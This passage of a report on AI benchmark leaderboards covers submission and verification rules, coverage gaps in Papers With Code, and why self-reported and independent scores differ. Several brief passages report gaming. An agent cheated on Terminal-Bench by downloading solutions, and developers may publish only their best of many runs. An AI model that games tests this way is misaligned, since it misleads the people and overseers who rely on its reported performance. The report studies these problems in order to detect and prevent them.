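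Contributors to SWE-bench run their own systems and submit the results as a pull request. The pull request includes the scoring software's output and the run's logs, according to Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*. SWE-bench keeps the official submissions and its current instructions in a GitHub repository. Contributors can do the scoring on their own computers or through a cloud service, except on the version with images, which requires the benchmark's own service.

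These records make an invented score harder to pass off, but contributors don't have to disclose how their systems work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found that, as of September 2025, 51 of the 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard (38%) came from systems without public code. On the smaller Lite leaderboard, nine of the 79 entries gave no information about which language model they used. Outsiders can't rerun such systems. In their earlier paper, Martinez and Franch defended this policy because it lets companies take part without revealing trade secrets. Requiring open code would probably have kept some of the best entries off the leaderboard, since the top score on Verified came from a closed system.

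As of November 2026, SWE-bench marks entries whose run its team "performed or directly checked". The two give quite different levels of assurance, and a reader can't tell from the mark alone which applies.

Rescoring also can't reveal a fault in the scoring rule, because it applies the same rule again. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected many of the patches. METR found that the opposite error was rare, with the grader rejecting valid patches for only one problem in 27. The SWE-bench scores in that study could therefore have been calculated correctly and still have overstated how much usable work the systems did.

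Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on tasks at a computer's command line, has much stricter submission rules. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* sets them out for version 2.1. The contributor runs the benchmark in Harbor, the software that manages the tests, and uploads the whole job. Harbor then checks several things automatically:

- The contributor owns the job, and it uses the right version of every task.
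- The agent attempted each task at least five times.
- Nobody changed the standard time limits or computing resources.
- The job includes a trajectory for each successful attempt, where the leaderboard requires one. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of what the agent did.

If the job passes, a language model analyses the trajectories. The leaderboard's administrators then review the submission and decide whether to publish it. The job becomes public so that reviewers can inspect it, and the contributor generally can't edit or delete it afterwards.

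The Terminal-Bench team made trajectories compulsory for version 2.0 after users found cases of cheating, including an agent that downloaded solutions from the internet. A downloaded solution can pass every test, so rescoring alone would not expose it. Under Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt that exploits a loophole scores zero, and contributors can challenge the finding. The team still relies on users to find some cheating after publication.

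These rules require five attempts at every task, which costs contributors about five times as much as one attempt. The public record may also reveal details of an agent that its developer would rather keep private.

### Rerunning code with sotabench

In October 2019, the Papers With Code team launched a free service that ran researchers' code on its GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, and measured the scores itself. It began with eight benchmarks for image recognition, translation and other tasks, according to Synced's *Sotabench* (2019).

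Papers With Code's *Welcome to sotabencheval!* explains the process for ImageNet. The researcher added a file called sotabench.py to the model's code repository. This file loaded the model and the test images, then passed the model's predictions to an evaluator that Papers With Code supplied. Each prediction included its image's ID so that the evaluator could match it with the correct answer. The file also gave the model's name and, optionally, a link to the paper.

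After trying the file on their own computer, the researcher connected the repository to the sotabench website. The service then reran the test whenever someone changed the code. According to Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench*, written at the time, the service compared the measured score with the one in the paper, allowing a margin of error that depended on the benchmark. The ImageNet page showed which models had reached their reported accuracy and how many images each could process per second. It also listed models from Papers With Code that nobody had tested yet.

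This could catch a paper whose public code didn't produce its published score, which careful copying wouldn't reveal. It could also catch a later change that broke the code. But the researcher wrote the test file and could put any logic in it, and the benchmarks were public, so a dishonest contributor could have looked up the answers. At the launch, some Reddit users raised the risk of cheating. Synced thought cheats would be easy to spot on such a public platform. That seems right for a test file that reads out the answers, but less so for a model trained on them, because its test file would look normal.

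It is unclear why sotabench ended. One of sotabench's code packages was last changed in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, which suggests that development had stopped by then. Cost is a plausible reason, since the service had to pay for a new run after every change to every connected repository. Someone also had to write an evaluator for each new benchmark, and researchers had to do extra work to take part. The eight benchmarks it started with were a small fraction of those on the main site.

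AI agents can now do much of the work of rerunning a paper's experiments, but the computing still costs money. Participants in the ICML 2026 Agent Repro Challenge used agents to test the claims in research papers, and the organisers gave out all 750 of their GPU credit allotments. For some papers, the main expense was access to commercial models, not GPUs. If the commercial model wasn't the subject of the research, participants could replace it with a comparable open one and still get full marks. This is a reasonable way to test a paper's general finding, but it can't confirm a leaderboard score because a different model will usually get a different score.

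### Runs by the operator

SWE-bench's team also runs language models itself, and says it tests every model with mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives the model a command line and no other tools. On the rest of the leaderboard, a high score may come from a better model or from better software around it. Using the same program for every model mostly removes that uncertainty, though the team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the program may not be comparable.

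Princeton University's HAL leaderboard uses "verified" in two senses on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In the benchmark's name, the word refers to the tasks, but the "Verified" column marks results that the HAL team has reproduced.

An operator's run can also differ from the standard test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solved 400 of those and none of the other 16 would score 82.6% on Epoch's version and 80% on the full 500. Both scores would be correct, but a reader could mistake the difference for an error in one of them.

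Operators can't run everything that people send them. Hugging Face tested models for one leaderboard on its own cluster, and the leaderboard's *FAQ* limited submissions to models in a stable version of the company's Transformers library, because running strangers' code would have been a security risk. The rule also kept out new designs until someone had added them to the library.

### Hugging Face Community Evals

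Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported. It puts scores that have been checked to different degrees on the same leaderboard and uses badges to tell them apart. It stores its records in the repositories that host models and datasets on the company's website.

The process starts when a benchmark's owner adds a file called eval.yaml to the dataset's repository. The file describes the benchmark's tasks and how to run them, in a format based on Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation harness. Hugging Face validates the file when the owner uploads it. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the owner must also ask the company to add the benchmark to an approved list, at least during the trial period. Early examples include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and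 Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many academic subjects.

A model's repository can have a folder called .eval_results, where each file gives one or more scores. Each entry must include only the benchmark, the task and the score. A contributor can also add the dataset version, the date, a source, a verification token and notes, such as whether the model could use tools. The website copies each score to the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard.

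The model's owner can add a score directly. Anyone else can propose one through a pull request, and the score appears on the model's page while the request is open. The table gives the condition for each badge.

| Badge | Condition | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The file has a valid token, which shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI | Who started the run, and whether the model had seen the questions in training |
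| Community | Someone proposed the score in a pull request that is still open | Whether the score is right |
| Source | The file links to logs or another outside source | Whether the source supports the score |
| Leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark's dataset | Anything about how someone obtained the score |

Only the verified badge involves a check of how a score was produced. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the matching data field as showing whether a result "has been independently verified". But the badge requires a particular computing service and harness, and doesn't require anyone other than the model's developer to start the run, so a developer could presumably earn it for its own model. The badge is still good evidence that the score came from a real run of the test.

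Hugging Face once used the token differently, for results from its own automatic evaluator. In *Add verifyToken field to evaluation results*, lewtun asked a model's owner to accept the tokens so that the results would stay "listed as verified".

The community badge disappears when the model's owner accepts the pull request, but the owner doesn't have to rerun the test first. A score without the badge may come from the owner or from an outsider whose number the owner accepted. EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation records, points out that the owner can also close the request or hide the result. This helps against spam, but it also lets owners remove unflattering scores for their models.

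An entry can get a source badge without anyone having read the source. Hugging Face's sample file gives a score for HLE, but its source link leads to a page named after MMLU-Pro, a different benchmark. The file is only a template. A real one with the same mismatch would still qualify for the badge, though a reader who followed the link would probably notice.

### Faults in the leaderboards themselves

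A correct score is of little use if the leaderboard mislabels or hides it. During their survey, Zhao and colleagues reported such problems to operators, mainly through GitHub and Hugging Face. They counted 476 confirmed cases and sorted 438 of them into eight kinds. The other 38 were ordinary software problems, such as typos and failed logins.

| Kind of fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing | Something is unclear or undefined | SeaEval listed hundreds of scores as −1, which is impossible |
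| Deprecated | Something is out of date | C-Eval's results on GitHub no longer matched those on its own website |
| Inaccessible | Something exists but users can't reach it | The OPUS-MT Dashboard showed at most 50 results for any benchmark |
| Misdisplayed | Something appears wrongly or not at all | Two ImageNet metrics were in the code of a Papers With Code page but not in its table |
| Mismatched | A label doesn't fit the facts | Papers With Code listed HumanEval, a test of writing code, under image classification |
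| Missing | Something expected is absent | GAOKAO-Bench had no scores for two types of exam question |
| Redundant | Something appears twice or has no use | A Papers With Code leaderboard had two identical results |
| Unresponsive | Something doesn't react to the user | KoLA's submission page didn't work |

Mismatches are probably the most dangerous errors for someone comparing models, because they can look normal. One leaderboard presented its scores as zero-shot, meaning that the model was given no worked examples, when they were ten-shot. Readers could not have noticed this from the numbers alone, as they could with a score of −1.

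To confirm cases, Zhao and colleagues relied on replies from operators, on other users and on their own weekly discussions. By the end of the study, 207 of the 476 cases had a fix. Operators had acknowledged another 65, and other users had confirmed three. The other 201 cases, or 42%, rested mainly on the researchers' own judgement. No operator had successfully disputed a case, but many never replied. The researchers opened 834 discussions on GitHub, some of them just to ask how a leaderboard worked, and got responses to 422.

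The 476 cases don't give an error rate, because a single report could cover hundreds of entries, as with SeaEval. The researchers worked mainly from documentation and records of past changes, so they probably missed problems that appear only in daily use, such as long delays. They also didn't set out to compare every score with its source, so they could easily have missed a plausible but wrong number. The study can't show whether open leaderboards have more faults than reviewed ones, because the researchers didn't count the entries without faults.

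### Open editing or gatekeeping?

Open editing lets people fix errors faster. When Zhao and colleagues found faults on Papers With Code, they corrected 45 leaderboards themselves. Elsewhere they had to report a fault or propose a fix and wait, and operators accepted 14 of their 20 pull requests. Open editing also allows much broader coverage, because people can add results for obscure benchmarks that no maintainer knows about.

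The case for correction by many people is weaker. A mistake gets corrected only if someone who knows the subject looks at the entry, notices the mistake and bothers to fix it. That is likely for ImageNet but much less so for a leaderboard with half a dozen results. For example, Ott and colleagues found conflicting ranking directions in the Papers With Code data that any registered user could have fixed. An open site also makes it as easy to delete a correct result as a wrong one.

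CodeSOTA, a would-be successor to Papers With Code, promises "editorial quality, not wiki noise" and results from its own runs. It has an interest in making Papers With Code look bad, and it is the work of one person, Kacper Wikiel. A single editor may well make fewer mistakes than a large group of contributors but can't cover nearly as much.

Gatekeeping also keeps out good results. ProteinShake's rule excludes a correct result until a journal or conference has accepted the paper, which can take months. The same rule would exclude every language model released without a conventional paper. A gatekeeper also may not be neutral. On Hugging Face, for example, developers can hide scores for their own models.

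Terminal-Bench suggests that the two approaches can work together. Its administrators decide what to publish, but outsiders found much of the cheating that led to the stricter rules. The outsiders needed to see how an agent had reached its answers, but they didn't need permission to edit the table. For a leaderboard that ranks systems closely, I think public logs and an easy way to report errors are more useful than open editing. Open editing makes more sense for a broad catalogue, where entries would often be missing without it.

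## How complete and up to date are the tables?

A leaderboard whose scores are all correct can still rank the wrong system first if nobody entered the best result. This was common on Papers With Code. By the best available estimate, the site had about a third of the record-setting results on the benchmarks it covered, though the true share could have been anywhere from a fifth to a little over half.

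### Counting the missing records

The estimate comes from Ott and colleagues, who wanted to know how far they could trust the site's data for their study of AI progress. They picked 20 datasets at random from the site, ten for language and ten for vision. They found 7,595 papers on Google Scholar that introduced or cited these datasets. They then read a random sample of 365 citing papers to see whether each one reported results on the dataset it cited, and whether those results were state of the art at the time.

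Most did not have any. Researchers often cite a dataset without testing anything on it, and only 14 of the 365 papers (3.84%) reported a new record. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 291 papers with records. Papers With Code had record results from 95 papers, which gives

coverage = 95 / (14/365 × 7,595) ≈ 95 / 291 ≈ 33%

It isn't entirely clear how Ott and colleagues counted the 14 papers. They describe their method as looking for results that were state of the art at the time and that Papers With Code did not cover, but they report the 14 simply as papers with "novel SOTA results". The formula only works if the 14 include records that the site already had. If all 14 were missing from the site, the estimated total would be 291 + 95 = 386 papers, and the coverage would be about 25%.

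The count of 14 is also small. Ott and colleagues chose the sample size for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which suits a share near 50% but is larger than the 3.84% they found. With four more record papers in the sample, the coverage estimate would have been 25%, and with four fewer it would have been 46%. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%. The table shows the coverage this range implies under both readings of the 14.

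| | Fewest records | Estimate | Most records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with a record | 2.3% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Papers with a record, out of 7,595 | 175 | 291 | 481 |
| Coverage if the 14 include records already on the site | 54% | 33% | 20% |
| Coverage if the 14 are only missing records | 35% | 25% | 16% |

The interval allows only for chance in the choice of papers. Another 20 datasets could have given a different estimate, especially if one or two famous ones supplied most of the 7,595 papers. The 20 also came from Papers With Code itself, so the estimate leaves out benchmarks the site didn't have. Counting those would lower the coverage. The estimate could also be too low, because Ott and colleagues judged records by comparing each result with the site's own data. They could have mistaken a result for a record when the paper that beat it was also missing.

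### Missing papers and missing results

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) got a much more favourable figure in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They searched Papers With Code for all 46,774 papers published at ten leading conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 58.9% of them. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, and their share was at least 86% in every year. On average, a paper on the site had nearly six times as many citations as a missing one.

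The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different things. Koch and colleagues counted papers that appeared on the site, whether or not anyone had entered their results, while Ott and colleagues counted record results. A well-known paper could have a page with an abstract and a link to its code, yet be absent from every leaderboard. Koch and colleagues warn that their check doesn't cover missing information within the papers listed.

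*Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) gives the example of a paper that used four datasets (COCO, ImageNet, Kinetics and Cityscapes) but appeared on Papers With Code only under COCO. Someone browsing the ImageNet papers would have missed it, but could have found it by searching for its title.

The samples also differed. Koch and colleagues looked only at leading conferences, while Ott and colleagues included any paper on Google Scholar that cited one of their datasets. As Singh and colleagues argued about search engines, a paper that raises the best score only slightly may attract few citations. Papers With Code was therefore good for finding influential papers but much less reliable for finding the highest score.

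### Old datasets and new papers

*ChatPD* (Xu, Ding and Wang, 2025) provides later evidence on how quickly the site kept up. It describes a program, also called ChatPD, that uses a language model to identify the datasets a paper uses. Xu and colleagues ran the program on AI preprints from 2024 and compared its output with Papers With Code in January 2025. The site had dataset information for 34.5% of the papers, and ChatPD had it for 85.5%.

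Most of that difference came from datasets that Papers With Code didn't have. When Xu and colleagues counted only datasets already on the site, ChatPD's coverage fell to 38.4%, just above the site's 34.5%. They separately tried to match 1,000 dataset descriptions from papers to the site's list by hand, and could match only 474. Some of the others were too vague to identify, such as "weather dataset", but most described datasets the site didn't list.

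The site did worst on recent papers. On the datasets they had in common, it was ahead of ChatPD for papers from early 2024 but behind for papers published after May. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the site's partial reliance on volunteers, who had had less time to deal with the newer papers.

Xu and colleagues also listed the ten most-used datasets that ChatPD had found but the site lacked in November 2024. Two months later, the site had added three of them. It still lacked UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers that 43 papers in their data had used. The ten also included an older dataset, California Housing, a standard set of house prices based on the 1990 US census. Because the list included only missing datasets, three in ten is a measure of how fast the site filled known gaps and is weak evidence of its overall coverage.

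These figures all concern dataset use. A paper can have the right dataset listed and still have no score on the leaderboard, so the share of 2024 papers with results on the site was probably lower than 34.5%. Xu and colleagues also labelled 119 papers by hand and found that only about 83% of the site's dataset links for them were correct, partly because its software picked up datasets that a paper had mentioned but not used.

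Older work had gaps as well. Koch and colleagues found 68.8% of the 2020 conference papers on the site, but only 38.9% of those from 2015. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that most of the older datasets in a check of 500 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022 had no entry on the site. Volunteers could have filled these gaps until the site stopped updating in 2025.

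### The long tail

About half of the benchmarks on Papers With Code had too few results to show a trend. Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision with at least one result. Of these, 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. The share was 50% for language and 52% for vision. To study how records develop, they wanted benchmarks with at least five record results spread over a year or more. 654 benchmarks (17%) qualified.

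Researchers concentrated on a few datasets. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the rest. Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets that had their first results in 2018. The median popular dataset had results from 14 papers, and the median unpopular one from two. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones had their own leaderboard. Leaderboards may attract researchers, but people may also be more willing to build a leaderboard for a dataset they expect to be popular.

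Some of this long tail is probably due to missing entries. Suppose a benchmark has results from five different dates, and each has a one-in-three chance of reaching the site. The chance that at least three of them appear is

10 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)² + 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ ≈ 21%

so about four in five such benchmarks would look as if hardly anyone used them. This is only a rough illustration, because the one-third estimate is for record results and missing entries aren't spread evenly. Volunteers are more likely to notice a gap on ImageNet than on a benchmark they have never heard of. Ott and colleagues accept that missing data may exaggerate the tail, but they think many benchmarks really did fail to catch on. That is plausible, since a new dataset often comes with a paper about one particular method, and other researchers may have no reason to use it.

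### What one missing row does to a trend

Gaps matter most to people who use the tables to measure progress. The table below gives invented scores for five systems, tested one per year on the same benchmark. The last three columns give the best score so far when the leaderboard is complete, when system C is missing and when system D is missing.

| Year | System | Score | Best so far, complete | Best so far, without C | Best so far, without D |
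|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2019 | B | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 2020 | C | 78 | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| 2021 | D | 82 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| 2022 | E | 81 | 82 | 82 | 81 |

In the complete table, the record rises by four points a year until 2021. If C is missing, there seems to be no progress in 2020, followed by a jump of eight points in 2021. A historian of the field might mistake that jump for a single breakthrough rather than two ordinary improvements. If D is missing, system E appears to set a record in 2022, although it scores one point lower than 2021's best system.

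A missing row can also change the apparent size of other improvements. Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the total progress on its benchmark:

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the final record. In the complete table, total progress is 82 − 70 = 12 points, so each four-point step counts as 33%. Without C, the step to D counts as 67%. If A is missing instead, total progress falls to eight points, and the steps to C and D count as 50% each, even though their scores and the gap between them are correct.

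Using this data, Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves from the 654 benchmarks into three groups. The largest group, with 460 curves, most resembled steady growth. Another 378 looked like an early plateau, and 241 looked like a plateau followed by a burst. Some of the bursts may be real breakthroughs, and others may come from gaps in the data. The shape of a curve can't distinguish the two, so checking would mean searching the literature for results from the plateau years.

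Studying many benchmarks together reduces the effect of any one gap, but it doesn't remove the bias. Copying errors aside, a missing row either leaves a leaderboard's best score unchanged or makes it too low, so these errors don't cancel out. Ott and colleagues considered coverage of one third good enough for analysing broad patterns. This seems reasonable for finding out when researchers became active in a field, but I would be much more cautious about the date or size of a particular jump in scores.

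The most recent points on a curve need extra care. In the data that Ott and colleagues used, the number of abandoned benchmarks (those with no further results) was highest in 2021. They suggest the cutoff date of their data partly explains this. Slow data entry would have the same effect, because a benchmark can look abandoned until a volunteer enters its latest results.

Other research inherits these gaps. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues built the database that Ott and colleagues used, and described it in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (2022). They designed it for studying AI tasks and capabilities across the whole field and tidied the categories and metrics by hand, but that couldn't restore results that nobody had entered. Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code to study who creates the datasets that researchers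 use, and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. If the site mostly missed obscure datasets from other institutions, the true share of those twelve would be lower.

### Coverage in 2026

The newer repositories count different things, so their sizes are hard to compare with each other or with Papers With Code.

| Repository | Size | What the number counts |
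|---|---|---|
| Papers With Code, the copy in *LEGOBench* | 70,559 | Result tuples |
| Every Eval Ever, 4 May 2026 | About 230,000 | Evaluation runs, each of one model and with one or more scores |
| Revived Papers With Code, 24 May 2026 | About 3,000 | Evaluation results that its software had added |
| CodeSOTA, undated | 1,519 | Results from the old Papers With Code that it had indexed |

Every Eval Ever is a shared repository of evaluation results from papers, leaderboards and the logs of test software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These totals do not show what share of published results it contains. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research preprints.

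The model count is somewhat inflated because the same model can appear under several spellings. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Together they would be the second most reported model, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice among the top 25.

Batzner and colleagues write that the top 25 models and the top 25 benchmarks each account for barely a quarter of the results. Their breakdown supports this for the benchmarks, which account for about 25% of the runs, but the top 25 models account for only about 8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o has by far the most runs of any model, with 4,443, which is less than 2% of the total.

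One import may explain much of the concentration among benchmarks. Hugging Face supplied 27,444 runs, which is exactly six times 4,574. Six benchmarks near the top of the list, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, have 4,574 runs or slightly more. It seems that one leaderboard, which tested thousands of models on the same six benchmarks, accounts for nearly half of the top 25's share. If so, the six benchmarks' high position is weak evidence of what researchers in general choose to test.

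Judging by the model names, five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba) made 23 of the 24 most reported AI systems, and OpenAI alone made 11. The top 25 also includes a human baseline. This is strong evidence of concentration at the top, but the 24 systems account for less than 8% of all runs, so they don't show the five companies' share of the whole repository. The list is also rather old, partly because older models have had more time to collect results. Its newest model is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

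The revived Papers With Code probably has a different bias. Niels Rogge started with models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs models whose weights are public, so closed commercial models, which are prominent in Every Eval Ever, were not the first priority. Rogge, posting as nielz_r, also said he chose only influential papers already known to have state-of-the-art results. This gets current leaders into the tables quickly, but it leaves out most of the earlier and weaker results that a reader would need to follow progress over time.

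CodeSOTA's *How it works* advertises 9,327 benchmarks preserved from Papers With Code. The 1,519 results CodeSOTA had indexed covered only 146 datasets, so most of those benchmarks probably still had no usable tables there.

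## Why do self-reported and independent scores differ?

In 2023, two evaluation harnesses tested Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One gave it 63.7% and the other 48.8%. The lower score was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where users noticed that it was far below the figure in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to how each harness prompted the model and marked its answers.

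### Three ways to mark one exam

Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, compared three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that made MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. The leaderboard used the Harness, and Meta had adapted the original code for its paper.

All three programs showed the model five solved examples, then a question with four answers labelled A to D, but the wording differed slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the Harness put "Choices:" before the answers.

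The programs differed more in how they marked answers. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the programs used these probabilities differently.

| Program | What it looks at | When the model gets the point |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | The right letter is the most probable of the four |
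| HELM | The text that the model writes | The model writes the right letter |
| Harness, January 2023 version | The probability of each full answer, letter and text together | The right answer is the most probable of the four |

If the most probable next token is "Zygote", which isn't one of the four answer letters, HELM marks the answer wrong. The original rule can still mark it correct, because only the four letters count.

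The Harness combines the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so length matters. If a three-token answer has a probability of 0.5 for each token, the whole answer has a probability of 0.125. An eight-token answer with 0.7 for each token has a probability of only about 0.058, so the short answer ranks higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length would reverse the ranking, so the choice of whether to do this can also change a score.

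The table shows six of the eight models that Hugging Face tested.

| MMLU score | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The Harness lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones. It also moved Falcon 40B to first place, from third under the other two programs. When they had to pick a letter, the two weakest models scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. They may have recognised some of the right answers without having learned to respond with a letter, which would explain why they did better when the full text counted.

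Hugging Face compared whole programs, so the scores don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the marking. The marking probably caused most of the gap, since the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts, yet their scores never differed by more than 2.4 points.

None of the three rules is simply wrong. Comparing only the letters helps the model somewhat by ruling out every other response. It also requires access to the probabilities, which companies selling closed models don't always provide. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

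### Prompts and sampling

The prompt seems to matter less for newer models on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* looked at how four popular software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library used its own prompt, some with an instruction to think step by step and some with an exact format for the last line.

The libraries also had different defaults for temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes chooses others. The default was 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

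Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant. A single run with 198 questions and a score of 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and Epoch saw similar differences when it repeated a run without changing anything.

Chance does not explain larger gaps well. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because organisations often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

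One remedy is to run every model the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this for the major models of the time, with the same five solved examples for each subject, and compared the results with the developers' own scores. It still had to use a different prompt for Claude.

### Missing questions and repeated attempts

Like Epoch AI, OpenAI has run only part of SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch, it tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure.

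The number of attempts can make a much larger difference than a few missing problems. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, its chance of getting it right at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Either figure is legitimate if it is clearly labelled. A developer can also run a whole test many times and publish only the best result, which is a form of gaming.

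A metric's label doesn't always match what was measured. WikiFact, a HELM test of factual knowledge, asks for five answers to each question and has a metric that takes all five into account. But HELM's published files for the models that Batzner and colleagues examined contain only one answer per question, so the five-answer score is identical to the one-answer score on every question.

### The software around an agent

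An AI agent needs a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and carries out the model's actions. Changing the scaffold can affect a score more than changing the model. The table shows results Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research.

| Accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
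|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The older model appears nine points better with CORE-Agent, but the newer one leads by more than 35 points with Claude Code. A reader who saw only one column could choose the wrong model, and a table that mixed the columns would be even more misleading.

The effect is smaller elsewhere but still large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Epoch found that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In tau-bench, a test for agents, a second language model plays the customer whom the agent has to help, and the choice of that model can also affect the score.

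### How the model is served

An independent tester usually accesses a model through an API, a connection to a company's servers. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through its own API than through the standard interface that most providers support.

Open models have an extra problem, because many companies host them and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. Others refused requests when they received too many. One host never received the instruction that set how long the model should reason, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three reasoning levels. In this experiment, Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so the gaps between hosts are larger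 than they would be on its leaderboard.

These faults affected new models most, which is a problem for leaderboards because independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out.

The provider of a closed model can also switch a tester to a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, several organisations couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because Anthropic's safeguards refused some prompts and sent others to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A score obtained this way partly measures the safeguards and the second model, though it may still be a fair guide to what a customer would get.

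### One loss, two perplexities

Sometimes two parties get exactly the same result from a model and report it differently. Perplexity, the measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is a good example. To calculate it, a program adds up the model's loss over the whole text (a penalty for each token that grows as the model gives that token less probability), divides by the length, and raises *e* to that power:

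perplexity = *e*^(total loss / length)

The length can be measured in tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues compared two evaluation programs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One counted tokens and the other words.

| Perplexity on WikiText | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Llama-2-7B's two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. A 1,000-word passage would then have 1,280 tokens and a total loss of about 2,174. Dividing that loss by the number of tokens gives about 1.70, and *e*^1.70 is about 5.47. Dividing it by the number of words gives about 2.174, and *e*^2.174 is about 8.79.

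A reader who found a perplexity of 5.47 in one paper and 8.79 in another might conclude that someone had damaged the model, for example by compressing it, because researchers often use perplexity to check for such damage.

The choice also affects comparisons between models, because each model splits words differently. The figures for OPT-6.7B imply only about 1.05 tokens per word. Its perplexity is twice that of Llama-2-7B measured per token, but only about 40% higher per word. A leaderboard with a single "perplexity" column could mix per-token and per-word figures.

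### A rerun of HELM

Batzner and colleagues also checked how well a careful outsider could reproduce published results. They reran three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the score on every question with HELM's own records. Matching questions by prompt text and correct answer worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

All three failures came from Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM selects 1,000 pairs of listings at random, using a fixed starting number so that everyone gets the same pairs. But a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, put the rows in a different order before the selection, so the rerun used none of the original 1,000 pairs. The question numbers still matched, so a comparison by number would have treated different questions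 as the same.

The largest mismatch among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. HELM cut off each answer at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's answers began with a line break, so nothing was left to mark and every score was zero. The rerun used different serving software, and its answers were not empty and got low scores rather than zero.

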